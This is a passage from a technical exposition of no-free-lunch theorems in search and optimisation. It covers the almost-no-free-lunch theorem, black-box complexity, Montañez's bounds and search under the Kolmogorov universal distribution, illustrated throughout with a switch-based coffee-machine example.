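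The bound of 2ε cannot be made smaller. Suppose a machine has one switch, exactly one of its two positions makes good coffee, and that position is "up" with probability 0.55. The block-uniform distribution, which gives each position probability one half, is at distance ε = 0.05 from this one. A tenant's first cup is good with probability 0.55 if they try "up" first and 0.45 if they try "down" first, a difference of 0.10, or 2ε.

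A small difference in probability can be a large relative advantage. Suppose a 30-switch machine has one good setting, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the manufacturer deliberately made it the factory setting. Otherwise, every setting is equally likely to be the good one. This distribution is within 0.01 of a block-uniform one. A tenant who tests a million settings has a 0.09 per cent chance of success if she leaves out the factory setting and a 1.09 per cent chance, about twelve times as high, if she includes it.

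The theorem holds approximately only where there is very little structure to use. For problems with much structure, the bound barely limits the gap. If the four functions that never get worse from A to C are equally likely, the nearest block-uniform distribution is at distance 1/3. The bound then allows a gap of 2/3, and the actual gap for the first cup is 1/2, since C is good on three of the four functions and A on one. On a three-switch machine that scores the number of switches in the right position, only 8 of the 1,120 functions with the same histogram are possible. The distance is at least 0.99, so the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing.

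### Repeated tests and other costs

Besides closure, which is a condition on the functions, the theorem makes assumptions about the search, including that it never repeats a test. Marshall and Hinton show that allowing repeats has the same effect as breaking closure. We can treat a second test of position A as a test of an extra position, A′, which always has the same value as A. The eight functions on a three-position dial then become eight functions on four positions. Shuffling their values gives all sixteen functions on four positions, including those where A and A′ differ. The eight are therefore not a closed set, so algorithms can differ in performance.

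Marshall and Hinton showed that repeating tests lowers performance. Their result compares the average score of a randomly chosen search order without repeats with that of a randomly chosen algorithm that repeats tests, and it holds for any set of functions with any probabilities. It applies to any performance measure that depends only on the distinct values a search has seen and never falls as the search sees more of them.

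The result depends heavily on the problem being "randomly chosen". On the 30-switch machine that counts right positions, a tenant who flips one switch at a time finds the best setting within 62 cups, even after forgetfully brewing every cup twice. Testing settings in random order without repeats takes about half a billion cups on average. The result is a warning for people who know nothing about their problem. Marshall and Hinton describe a game in which someone offers you an algorithm that did well on one set of problems, and you have one chance to use it on a problem from another set about which you know nothing. They advise testing the options in random order instead, but concede that such complete ignorance is rare.

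Repeating a test also makes sense when results are noisy. If the same setting makes slightly different coffee each morning, one cup isn't enough to determine that setting's value. Alabert and colleagues name noisy functions as an open problem for the theory.

Because the theorem counts only evaluations, methods that tie can still differ in how much money and time they take. If some settings use twice as many beans as others, a tenant who tries the settings with fewer beans first spends less for sequences of values that are, on average, no worse. Two algorithms may also tie after a thousand tests even though one needs an hour of computing to choose each test. On a closed set, the simplest method therefore takes the least total time. Marshall and Hinton point out that exhaustive search is hard to beat here because it doesn't need a list of what it has tested. For a 30-switch machine, a counter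 with 30 binary digits is enough to keep track.

### Fewer measures and fewer algorithms

If a set of functions is closed under permutation, all algorithms tie on all performance measures. Most people want to compare only certain algorithms or measures, and in those comparisons algorithms can tie on much smaller sets.

Suppose a machine has seven settings, numbered 1 to 7, and exactly three are good. The good settings form one of seven equally likely triples: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 or 356. This set of functions is not closed under permutation, which would require all 35 possible triples. Each setting appears in three of the seven triples, and any two settings appear together in exactly one. Whatever setting an algorithm tests first, and however it chooses a different second one, both are good on one function, only the first is good on two, only the second is good on two, and neither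 is good on the remaining two. All algorithms therefore tie on every measure that uses only two tests. A third test can break the tie, because settings 1, 2 and 3 include a good one in all seven cases, while settings 1, 2 and 4 include one in only six.

So a set can fail the exact condition and still give no advantage to a searcher who makes only two tests. For people who want a good option, the natural measure is the best value found so far. Alabert and colleagues point out that a tie on this measure alone is a much weaker property than a tie on all measures, and they leave open what such a tie requires when the options form a continuum.

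The performance measure must also depend on only one algorithm's results. McDermott reports Corne and Knowles's observation that the tie can fail when a score compares two algorithms on the same function. People often use such scores when a design has several goals, such as strength and low weight.

One can also limit the number of algorithms, as Whitley and Rowe did in their *focused* no-free-lunch theorems of 2008, which McDermott reviews. The original proof showed that for any two algorithms a and b and any function f, there is exactly one function, f₂, on which b produces the same sequence of values that a produces on f. Likewise, there is exactly one function, f₃, on which b produces the sequence that a produces on f₂, and so on. Since there are finitely many functions and no two lead to the same one, the chain eventually returns to f. Over the functions in the chain, a and b produce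 the same sequences, so they tie on every measure.

The chain can be very short. If a tests the settings of a 30-switch machine in order and b tests them in reverse, any function and its mirror image form a chain. The two algorithms tie on that pair, although the smallest closed set containing a needle function has more than a billion members. A third algorithm may not tie with them on that pair. Joyce and Herrmann restricted the performance measures as well as the algorithms, which can shrink the set further. On a three-position dial, the orders A, B, C and C, B, A both test B second, so they tie on the quality of the second cup for each individual function.

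McDermott argues that these theorems add little in practice, although they apply to sets that aren't closed and so seem to rule out gaining an advantage from structure. They imply that any method that beats random search on some problems does worse on others, which already followed from the closure theorem. They don't show that anyone wants to solve those other problems, and the published examples are toy problems. He seems right, at least until someone finds a set of this kind among problems that people care about.

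### Infinite search spaces

Researchers disagree about whether the theorem holds for a dial that turns smoothly and so has infinitely many positions. Auger and Teytaud argued that it doesn't. Alabert and colleagues agree for almost all cases, but they found two exceptions. Algorithms perform equally well if the quality at every position is an independent draw from the same distribution, or if all positions have the same, randomly drawn quality.

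The independent case disappears if we require the random function to be *measurable*, a technical condition that, roughly speaking, lets us average the quality over a stretch of the dial. One algorithm can start with any two positions, and another with any other two. If such algorithms always tie on every measure and the qualities have finite variance, all pairs of positions must have the same correlation, whatever the distance between them. But measurability makes the correlation approach 1 as two positions move closer together. The common correlation must therefore be 1, so any two positions have the same quality with probability 1 and there is no need to search.

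Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009) disagree in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*. They argue that Auger and Teytaud's conclusion has more to do with the limits of probability than with search. They state the theorem without probabilities, comparing the whole collections of sequences that two algorithms produce over a set of functions rather than average scores. In this form the theorem holds for search spaces of any size, and closure under permutation is again the exact condition.

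On an infinite space such as the positive integers, the theorem needs a new restriction. An algorithm could test 1, 3, 5 and all the other odd numbers before any even one, and so never reach 2 in finitely many tests. The theorem therefore covers only "efficient" algorithms, which get through the space in the shortest possible infinite sequence. Performance measures that use only a fixed, finite number of tests don't need this restriction.

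The two sides are answering different questions, and both can be right. Consider the functions that mark exactly one positive integer as good. The set of these functions is closed, and any algorithm that tests a hundred different integers finds the good one for exactly a hundred of the functions and misses it for infinitely many. Rowe and colleagues describe this symmetry. But no probability distribution can make all the positive integers equally likely, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Some integers must be more probable than others, and a searcher who tries the most probable ones first does better. The result of Alabert and colleagues is more useful to someone who wants to know her chances.

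McDermott stays out of the dispute, partly because computers in effect work with finitely many numbers. Alabert and colleagues reply that arbitrary-precision computing is now common.

### Competing players

In all these cases the score depends only on the values the searcher has seen. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* studies self-play, where this isn't true. A program plays training games against itself and then selects a champion to face an opponent. The champion's quality depends on the opponent's best reply, which may never have come up in training.

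Their smallest example has a player with two moves and an opponent with two replies to each. Each combination gives the player a payoff of either 1/2 or 1, so there are sixteen possible games. The player wants the move with the higher guaranteed payoff, meaning the payoff after the opponent's best reply. Suppose that in training one reply to move 1 gave 1/2 and one reply to move 2 gave 1. Four games fit these results, and move 1 guarantees 1/2 in all of them. Move 2 guarantees 1 in two of them and 1/2 in the other two, for an average of 3/4. A program that picks move 2 therefore does better on average than one that picks move 1, even though both have played the same training games and all sixteen games count equally.

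The choice of training games matters too. A program that plays two of them can test both replies to move 1 or one reply to each move. If it then always picks the move with the higher average guarantee, its guaranteed payoff over the sixteen games averages 23/32 when it tests both replies to move 1 and 22/32 when it tests one reply to each move. The first plan does better in one game and equally well in the other fifteen. Wolpert and Macready find that the first plan also does better on average in larger games, although the second does better in some of the games they simulate.

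A program can also save tests. Once it has established that move 1 guarantees a certain payoff, a single worse result for move 2 rules that move out, so the program can skip the remaining replies to it. Over all possible games, a method that skips these tests is more efficient than one that doesn't. The advantage doesn't require a perfect opponent. In the two-move example, move 2 still leads by 1/4 on average even if the opponent knows only one of the four payoffs.

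The theorem can hold even when there is competition. Wolpert and Macready argue that it applies to most biological evolution, where species adapt to one another but nobody selects a champion for a final contest. Their argument assumes that populations never return to exactly the same state, which Wolpert and Macready consider a reasonable approximation.

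## The almost-no-free-lunch theorem

Search algorithms don't have to perform equally well on a set of functions that isn't closed under permutation. But in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2001) proved what they called the almost-no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, for any search method and any function, there are many closely related functions on which the method almost always misses the best option. This gives us reason to doubt that any one method can do well on every function with some structure.

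In the version that Jansen teaches, the options are the 2ⁿ settings of n switches, and f gives each setting a whole-number value from 0 to N − 1. Take any search algorithm, with or without random choices. There are at least

N^(2^(n/3) − 1)

altered functions, which can also take the value N, whose best option the algorithm fails to find within 2^(n/3) evaluations with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n/3).

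Exponentially many of these functions are only slightly more complex than f. The increase is at most a constant multiple of n, whether we measure complexity by evaluation time, circuit size or the length of the shortest program for the function.

For a coffee machine with 30 switches and scores from 0 to 10, n is 30 and N is 11. Whatever method the tenant uses, there are at least 11¹⁰²³ altered functions (a number with 1,066 digits) in which a cup scores 11 and she has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it within 1,024 tests.

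### Hiding a better cup

In the proof, we put the new best cup where the tenant is unlikely to look. We divide the settings into blocks by the positions of the first 20 switches. This gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 blocks, each with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings.

Suppose the tenant runs her method on the original function f for 1,024 tests. She can enter at most 1,024 blocks, so her probabilities of entering each block add up to at most 1,024. The average over all 1,048,576 blocks is therefore at most 1,024/1,048,576 = 1/1,024, so there is at least one block that she enters with probability at most 1/1,024.

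We now change f only inside that block, giving one setting the value 11 and each of the other 1,023 settings any of the original eleven scores. Every setting outside the block scores at most 10, so the best cup is inside it. Until the tenant enters the block, every cup tastes as it did under f, so with the same coin tosses she makes the same choices. Her chance of entering the block is still at most 1 in 1,024. There are 11¹⁰²³ ways to fill in the other settings, which gives the number in the theorem.

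For general n, there are 2^(2n/3) blocks of 2^(n/3) settings, and the same division gives 2^(n/3)/2^(2n/3) = 2^(−n/3). (This assumes that n is a multiple of 3.)

The theorem needs only one such block, but there are usually many. If the tenant's method is deterministic, there are at least 1,047,552 blocks she never enters. If it is randomised, fewer than a tenth of the blocks can have an entry probability of 1 per cent or more, because otherwise the average entry probability would be too high.

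The altered function can be almost as simple as f. We can change the value to 11 at one setting in the block and leave every other value alone. A program for f then needs one extra line, which checks for that setting and returns 11. Specifying the setting takes 30 bits, and checking for it takes at most 30 comparisons. We can choose any of the 1,024 settings in the block, or any of 2^(n/3) for general n.

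This makes the limit non-trivial, because the altered functions keep nearly all the structure of f.

The argument also works with budgets other than 2^(n/3) tests. Smaller blocks allow a larger budget but leave fewer ways to fill in the block. *Raven* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating AI agents, uses the same kind of argument with single positions in place of blocks. It shows that sharing the tests among several agents doesn't help, because together they amount to one search method with the same total budget.

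### What "almost" means

The almost-no-free-lunch theorem starts from one method and one function and shows that the method fails on many functions related to that one. Another method may succeed on them. A tenant who happens to test the hidden setting first finds the best cup immediately, but she fails on other altered functions. Although the theorem's name suggests that all methods have nearly the same average performance, the theorem isn't about averages. Everitt and colleagues use a similar name for a different result, about a distribution that favours functions with short descriptions.

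The theorem partly supports the reader who called the fugu problem an instance of no free lunch, since it shows that a search can fail on simple problems. But like the original theorem, it assumes that the searcher survives every test.

Droste and colleagues concluded that a search method relies on some idea of where to look, and can succeed only on functions that give "the right hints". Hill climbing, for example, follows improvements from one setting to its neighbours. Changing the function's value at a single distant setting leaves all those hints in place but makes them misleading.

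### Whether missing the optimum matters

A tenant who misses the hidden cup may still have one that is good enough for her. Suppose again that the coffee's quality is the number of switches in their right positions. She reaches a cup worth 30 within 31 tests. If someone secretly makes one distant setting worth 31, she almost certainly misses it, but she still gets the cup worth 30, which is only one point below the best.

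Wegener (2004) makes a similar point in *Randomized Search Heuristics as an Alternative to Exact Optimization*, although he helped prove the theorem. He writes that the aim of such heuristics is to come close to the optimum and that "exact optimization is not necessary".

This defence depends on how much better the hidden option is. The proof requires it to be better than every other option but doesn't limit by how much. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003) consider functions with one hidden best setting. On a 30-switch machine, the coffee would be worth the number of switches that are on, except at one secret setting, where it would be worth 60. Hill climbing usually leads to the setting with all switches on, which is only half as good. When the secret setting has few switches on, typical methods take much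 longer than random search to find it, because the scores lead them away from it. In drug design, the difference could be between a mixture that eases symptoms and one that cures the disease.

It is harder to know how often real problems contain such options. McDermott knew of no result showing that people care about the functions on which their methods lose to random search. But a searcher who misses a hidden optimum usually gets no sign that it was there, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Exact methods prove which option is best, so they can show whether a search missed it, but only for problems they can solve.

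Some hidden optima come from the way people score a problem. Suppose a company wants the shortest route from its depot to each town. A search method proposes complete route plans, and each plan's score is the sum of its route lengths, with a missing road counted as infinitely long. If only one plan avoids missing roads, every other plan has an infinite score, and the searcher faces a needle function. According to Wegener, every black-box method can need exponential time when it receives only the sum. If it receives the length of each route separately, a simple evolutionary algorithm takes time of order n³ on average for n places. The company can therefore remove this difficulty by reporting the separate lengths.

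### Black-box complexity

A tenant who knows that her machine counts switches in the right positions can rule out a secret cup worth 31. The almost-no-free-lunch theorem then doesn't limit her search, because the altered functions aren't in the class she considers possible. To find out how hard her search still is, she needs a limit for that class.

*Black-box complexity*, which Droste and colleagues use for this purpose, is the fewest evaluations with which any method can handle a class. For each algorithm, we find the function in the class on which it needs the most evaluations on average to reach a best option. The black-box complexity is the lowest such number that any algorithm achieves:

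B(F) = min over algorithms a of (max over functions f in F of E[T(a, f)])

Here F is the class, T(a, f) is the number of evaluations up to the first test of a best option, and E is the average over the algorithm's random choices.

No class has a complexity above (|X| + 1)/2, because testing options in random order never takes longer than that on average. Needle functions reach this limit, as do the functions with a secret cup worth 60. At the other extreme, a class with a single function has complexity 1.

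To prove that every algorithm needs at least a certain number of tests, researchers use a principle due to Andrew Yao. They choose a probability for each function in the class and work out the average number of tests the best deterministic algorithm needs. No randomised algorithm can do better than this in its worst case, because a randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. Its average over the functions can't beat the best of them, and its worst case can't be better than its average. Wegener describes this as a game in which the algorithm's designer pays an adversary one euro per test.

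A class of functions can be hard even if hill climbing never gets stuck. On a *unimodal* function, every setting except the best has a better neighbour, and many people believed such functions were easy. Wegener reports David Aldous's result for unimodal functions on which no two settings have the same value. This class has a black-box complexity of 2^(n/2), apart from factors that grow no faster than a power of n. The climb to the best setting can be extremely long, and no method can always find a shortcut.

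### Few tests and a long calculation

Black-box complexity doesn't count the time a searcher spends thinking between evaluations. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), in which language models propose search algorithms and prove bounds on their running time, justifies this by assuming that evaluations take the most time. That assumption fails badly for some classes.

On a *quadratic* function of n switches, each switch that is on adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and so does each pair of switches that are both on. If xᵢ is 1 when switch i is on and 0 when it is off, then

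f(x) = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where the last sum covers each pair of switches once. The tenant doesn't know the weights w, but Jansen explains how she can find them all.

She first tests the machine with every switch off, which gives w₀. Suppose this cup is worth 5. She then turns on each switch by itself. If switch 1 alone gives 7 and switch 2 alone gives 6, their weights are 2 and 1. Next she turns on each pair. Without any interaction, switches 1 and 2 together would give 8, so if the cup is worth only 4, the pair has a weight of −4. After testing all the pairs she knows the whole function. She can calculate the best setting without brewing anything and then test it, for a total of

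n(n − 1)/2 + n + 2

evaluations. This comes to 467 for 30 switches and 5,052 for 100.

The calculation can be far harder than the tests. Finding the best setting of a quadratic function is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge range of problems that most experts believe have none. One of these is MAX-2-SAT, where the task is to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a list. Each condition has a form like "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is on", where either "on" can be replaced by "off". The expression x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is 1 if the example condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the expressions for all the conditions gives a quadratic function that counts how many are satisfied.

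With 100 switches, a computer checking a billion settings a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods solve many cases much faster, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case.

In the worst case, the tenant still has to do an exhaustive search, or something nearly as slow, but she can do it by calculation instead of brewing. With 30 switches and two minutes a cup, the 467 tests take less than 16 hours, and a computer can then check every setting of the known function in seconds. Brewing every setting would take about four thousand years. The method depends on the function being quadratic. If three switches interact, her formula can be wrong about settings she hasn't tried.

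### How many problems suit a method

Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, asks on what proportion of problems a given method can greatly outperform random guessing. In his framework, a problem consists of a target and a source of information. The target is a set of k options that count as a success, and the source might be the taste of the coffee. A random guess hits the target with probability p = k/|X|. Let q be the method's average probability of hitting the target per test. For any threshold q_min, the proportion of problems on which q is at least q_min can't exceed

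p/q_min

Suppose a thousand settings of the 30-switch machine are good. A method can then average a 1 per cent chance of success per test on at most about one problem in 10,700. In general, a method can be 2ᵇ times as successful as random guessing on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the problems.

The proof takes one piece of information at a time. The searcher can't see the target, so the information alone determines how she spreads her tests over the options. Averaged over all possible targets of size k, her chance of a hit is exactly p. Her chance can therefore reach q_min on at most a fraction p/q_min of the targets, since otherwise the average would be higher than p. This limit holds for every piece of information, so it holds for all the problems together.

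The weakness of this result is that Montañez counts every combination of target and information, even when the two are unrelated. Most of these problems are like tasting the coffee in one flat to find the best setting for a machine in another. A real tenant is looking for settings that make good coffee, and the coffee she tastes is evidence of which settings do.

Montañez also claims to have answered the objection that real problems aren't uniformly distributed. His reason is that favourable problems are rare "regardless of which distribution holds over them in the real world". They are rare as a share of the list of possible problems, but a distribution can still give them most of the probability, and then a method that suits them usually works. He accepts that a method can't have an advantage on average unless this is so.

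His bound for related targets and information is more useful:

q ≤ (I + D + 1)/log₂(|X|/k)

Here q is the average success per test over the problems one actually meets. I is the average number of bits of information that the source gives about the target. D measures how predictable the target is beforehand, and is 0 if all targets are equally likely. Suppose one of 2³⁰ equally likely settings is the target, and the previous tenant has left a note that names it with probability 1/6 and is otherwise blank. The note gives 30/6 = 5 bits on average, so the bound is (5 + 1)/30 = 1/5. A tenant who tests one setting, following the note unless it is blank, succeeds about 1/6 of the time, which is close to the bound. If the note always names the target, the bound exceeds 1 and so doesn't limit q.

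*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) extends this work by fixing the target and varying the information. Because a method's probabilities add up to 1, it can favour one target only by disfavouring others, so no single bias helps with every target.

### Trading knowledge for tests

Recent work has begun to measure how much knowledge a searcher needs to avoid a long search. In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) studies searches for a computer program that produces a given sequence of numbers, where the searcher sees only a score for each candidate program. The difficulty depends on the *coupling width*, the largest number of choices in the program that the searcher must change together before the score improves.

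One of Silva's examples is equivalent to a coffee machine whose switches form groups in a known order. The score is the number of groups that are entirely right before the first wrong one. The best method tests one setting and then works through the combinations for each wrong group in turn. For k switches in groups of κ, it needs on average

1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2

tests, if every setting is equally likely to be the right one. For 30 switches, the results are as follows.

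| Switches per group | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 94 |
| 10 | 1,535.5 |
| 15 | 32,768 |
| 30 | 536,870,912.5 |

With a single group of 30, this is a needle function. The smaller groups give the tenant hints along the way, which makes the search much shorter.

Silva also proves that each bit of knowledge about a program's structure can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. For example, a tenant who learns the right positions of five switches on a needle machine reduces 2³⁰ settings to 2²⁵. The proof assumes, among other strict conditions, that only one program produces the sequence and that the score shows only whether a candidate reproduces it exactly.

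A searcher who may look at more than the score can sometimes avoid a long search. In another of Silva's examples, a search by score needs about 2ᵏ/2 tests on average to find k unknown choices, but a little arithmetic on the first number in the sequence gives them all. But if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as cryptographers generally assume, then for every fast method there is a family of sequences with short, fast programs, and the method fails to find almost all of those programs.

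Silva's own system combines search by score with this kind of inference. It found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences, but many of the sequences were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones.

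## Search when simple functions are more probable

A list of the scores for every setting of a 30-switch coffee machine, with scores from 0 to 10, takes up about 464 megabytes. If the machine scores one point for every three switches in the right position, a few lines of code can compute the same list. Most functions have no such short program, but the ones people want to optimise usually do. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, gives the example of an evolutionary algorithm that searches strings of 500 bytes, with a 4-byte score for each. Listing every score would take 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ bits, which no computer could store, while the program that computes them might take up tens of megabytes.

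One alternative to the uniform average gives more weight to functions with short programs. Under this weighting, some search methods do better than others, but the average search can still be very long.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares a string of a million ones with a record of a million coin tosses. The phrase "one million ones" describes the first completely, but the second would probably need a description of about a million bits.

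K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes how an objective function f matches options to values. The program can read the list of options X and the list of possible values Y, so it doesn't have to describe those lists.

Few strings have a description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states more generally that all but exponentially few sequences of a given length are incompressible. A function that labels each setting of a 20-switch machine good or bad can be written as a string of 1,048,576 bits, so nearly all such functions are incompressible too.

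### The universal distribution

Everitt and colleagues replace the uniform average with the *universal distribution*, which gives a function f the probability

m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f))

where c is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, so a function that needs ten more bits than another is 1,024 times less probable.

We can get the same distribution, up to a constant factor, by tossing a coin for each bit of a program and running the result. A given program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), so functions with short programs appear most often. No complete program may be the beginning of another, so that the computer can detect where each one ends. This also ensures that the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1.

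Everitt and colleagues argue that this distribution is natural if some unknown computer program generated the objective function. It also fits Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Under it, if the first hundred results follow a simple polynomial, the next one probably will too. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under the uniform distribution, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

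The distribution m is "universal" because, for any distribution that a program can compute, there is a fixed fraction such that m gives every function at least that fraction of its probability under the other distribution. The fraction may be tiny, but it doesn't depend on the function.

It is less clear that the world works this way. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". This objection matters less for a finite search space, where a program can compute any function by listing its values. The exact weighting is harder to defend. A manufacturer may well prefer simple designs, but there is no obvious reason why each extra bit of description should make a design half as common.

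### Streeter's result

Streeter first considered the set of functions with programs of at most k bits, all equally likely. On the 30-switch machine, the function that makes coffee good whenever the first switch is on has a short program. But because half of the settings are good, there are roughly 2 to the power 2³⁰ ways to shuffle them. Fewer than 2^(k+1) functions have programs of at most k bits, so unless k is over a billion bits, or about 134 megabytes, some of the shuffles must be missing from the set. The set therefore isn't closed under permutation, and search methods no longer all perform equally well on average.

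With 32-byte options and one-byte scores, a tie would be possible only if the limit on program length were at least about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits. Streeter compares this with the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

Limiting program length breaks the tie between search algorithms because the limit admits functions like the first-switch rule but excludes most of their shuffles, which have no pattern and so no short program. Having short programs is not enough by itself. Every needle function has one, but shuffling a needle function always gives another needle function, so all algorithms still perform equally on average over that set.

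A similar counting argument applies to the universal distribution. A function with a program of k bits has probability at least 2^(−k), and at most 2ᵏ functions can have a probability that high. If the function has more than 2ᵏ shuffles, it must be more probable than some of them, so the distribution isn't block-uniform.

Streeter acknowledged that this result does not show that any algorithm beats random or exhaustive search, or that the methods differ on a performance measure people would normally use.

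### A free lunch from two needles

Everitt and colleagues proved a version that requires only a large enough search space. They compared two needle functions that differ only in the needle's position.

One needle function has its needle at the first option on the list. A program for it only has to output 1 at the first option and 0 elsewhere, so its length stays below some constant however long the list is. But no program may be the beginning of another, so at most half of the |X| needle functions can have programs of log₂|X| − 1 bits or less. At least one needle function therefore needs a longer program. Once |X| is large enough, this function is more complex than the first and so less probable, although each is a shuffle of the other.

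On a 20-switch machine, for example, some needle function needs a program longer than 19 bits. If the program for "good only with every switch off" takes 10 bits, the all-off function is over 500 times as probable as the one with the longer program.

The methods also differ in the number of tests needed to find a best option, a measure people care about. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing two methods that test nearly the whole space in the same order. If every value so far is 0, one method next tests the first option on the list, which is more likely to be the best, and the other tests an option with no short description. But the number of tests needed differs by at most one, and only at the end of an almost exhaustive search.

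The advantage can be larger. Suppose again that "good only with every switch off" has a 10-bit program, and so a probability of at least 1/1,024. A tenant tests that setting first and the others in random order. On this function, she needs one test, while random search needs 524,288.5 on average. On any other function, moving one setting to the front delays her by at most one test. Over the whole distribution, she therefore needs at least 511 fewer tests on average than random search. With a 20-bit program, the same calculation doesn't guarantee any saving.

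### Why the average search remains long

Everitt and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any method can gain. Suppose a computer program can carry out the tenant's search method. A second program can then simulate the method on every possible function and output one on which it finds the best option last. This second program consists of the method's own program and some fixed instructions, so its length doesn't grow with the number of options. The function that defeats the method is therefore simple, and its probability stays above some constant c_a as the search space grows. Since the method needs |X| tests on that function, its average over the whole distribution is at least

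c_a × |X|

For example, suppose a tenant tries the settings in binary counting order, from all switches off to all on. The worst function for her search is the one where coffee is good only with every switch on, and that function takes only a few words to describe.

The argument covers any performance measure for which a program can tell which of two results is better. For these measures, the average score is at least a constant fraction of the highest possible score. If high scores are bad, as when the score is the number of tests, no method can do very well. If high scores are good, every method, including one designed to fail, averages at least that fraction of the maximum, though the fraction may be tiny.

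This proof doesn't cover methods that no program can carry out. The best method for the universal distribution is one of them, because no program can compute K(f) for every function. Everitt and colleagues cover these methods with a second proof, which applies only to the number of tests and relies on needle functions.

A program for a needle function consists of the needle's address and a part that is the same wherever the needle is. If |X| = 1,048,576, the address takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Finding the needle takes (1,048,576 + 1)/2 tests on average, or about 524,289. One more switch doubles |X|, which adds only one bit to the address but doubles the average search to more than a million tests.

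Let d be the length of the fixed part. Each needle function then has probability at least 2^(−d)/|X|. There are |X| of them, so together they have probability at least 2^(−d), no matter how large the search space is. Any method needs (|X| + 1)/2 tests on average over the needle functions, so its average over the whole distribution is at least

2^(−d) × (|X| + 1)/2

Random search never averages more than (|X| + 1)/2 tests, so the best possible method's average grows in proportion to |X|, and only the constant of proportionality is uncertain.

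### How small the constants can be

The constant may be so small that the limit has no practical effect. Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating their result, because c_a is around 2^(−100) for a method that takes 100 bits to describe. On the 30-switch machine, this guarantees an average of at least 2^(−70) tests, which is uninformative because every search needs at least one. The guarantee exceeds one test only when the machine has more than 100 switches.

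The bound from needle functions can be stronger. If the fixed part of the program takes 10 bits, every method needs at least 512 tests on average on the 20-switch machine, which is still only 0.05 per cent of the settings. The theorem would still hold if one method came close to this figure and another needed hundreds of thousands of tests.

An average can also be high because a few improbable functions take very many tests. Suppose a tenant finds the best cup within ten tests on all functions except needle functions, which together have a probability of 1/1,024. Her average is still over 500 tests, because she needs half a million on the needle functions. If she would give up after a hundred cups anyway, the average is a poor guide to how her search is likely to go.

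The theorem therefore mainly describes what happens as search spaces grow very large. It shows that a preference for simple functions can't by itself make the average search short in every large space. It doesn't settle whether a particular method is good enough for the computers people have.

### The choice of programming language

These constants depend on the programming language in which we measure complexity. In the theory, this is the language of a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. An interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another, so a function's complexity in two languages differs by at most a constant, which depends on the languages but not on the function.

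Sterkenburg points out that this constant matters. For any two fixed languages, the measures of complexity per symbol converge as sequences get longer. But for any fixed sequence, we can choose two languages whose measures of its complexity differ by as much as we like. For example, a tenant could invent a language in which a one-bit program describes a needle function of her choice.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that even universal measures can be distributed arbitrarily over sequences of any given length. The free lunch can therefore disappear on a particular machine. Suppose a language has a special rule for the 20-switch machine with good or bad cups. A program can list the 1,048,576 values, but any other program must begin with enough padding to make it longer than the list. Every function on this machine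 then has the same complexity, and all search methods tie. The language is a legitimate choice because it can still express every program. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the size at which a free lunch must appear depends on the language.

Nobody would choose this language for a practical purpose. Discussing a small classification example, Lattimore and Hutter say such quirks disappear for natural reference machines once there are more than about a thousand cases. That is plausible, but someone still has to decide which languages are natural. Sterkenburg thinks arguments for a preferred language look suspiciously like arguments for a particular bias, which the universal distribution was meant to avoid.

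Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring complexity relative to someone with access to all existing information. "Text of Hamlet" is a complete description of the play to a reader who knows where to find a copy. If the coffee machine's manual is online and gives the best setting, a program can look it up, and the corresponding function becomes simple. Someone with access to a better language can also use that language, so the initial choice of language matters much less.

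This is a sensible answer for a tenant who has a manual, but it doesn't remove the limit on search, because a program for a needle function can ignore the extra information. The total probability of the needle functions still doesn't shrink as the space grows, and the manual helps only with the needles it mentions.

### Simplicity in search and in prediction

A function's complexity is a poor guide to how long it takes to search. The table below compares three kinds of function on a 20-switch machine. The lengths omit a constant that depends on the language.

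| How the machine scores coffee | Typical length of description | Tests to find a best setting |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss made each setting good or bad | 1,048,576 bits | About 2 on average |
| One setting is good and the rest are bad | 20 bits | About 524,289 on average |
| The score is the number of switches in their right positions | 20 bits | At most 21 |

The random function is as complex as a function can be, but half of its settings are good. The other two functions are equally simple, since describing either one means specifying 20 switch positions, but only the counting function gives the tenant clues during the search.

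Everitt and colleagues conclude that search difficulty needs a different measure, but say they are unsure what it should be. Silva's coupling width distinguishes the two simple functions in the table, since it can be 20 for a needle function but is only 1 for the counting function. But the lower bound based on coupling width concerns the worst case, so it doesn't fully replace complexity.

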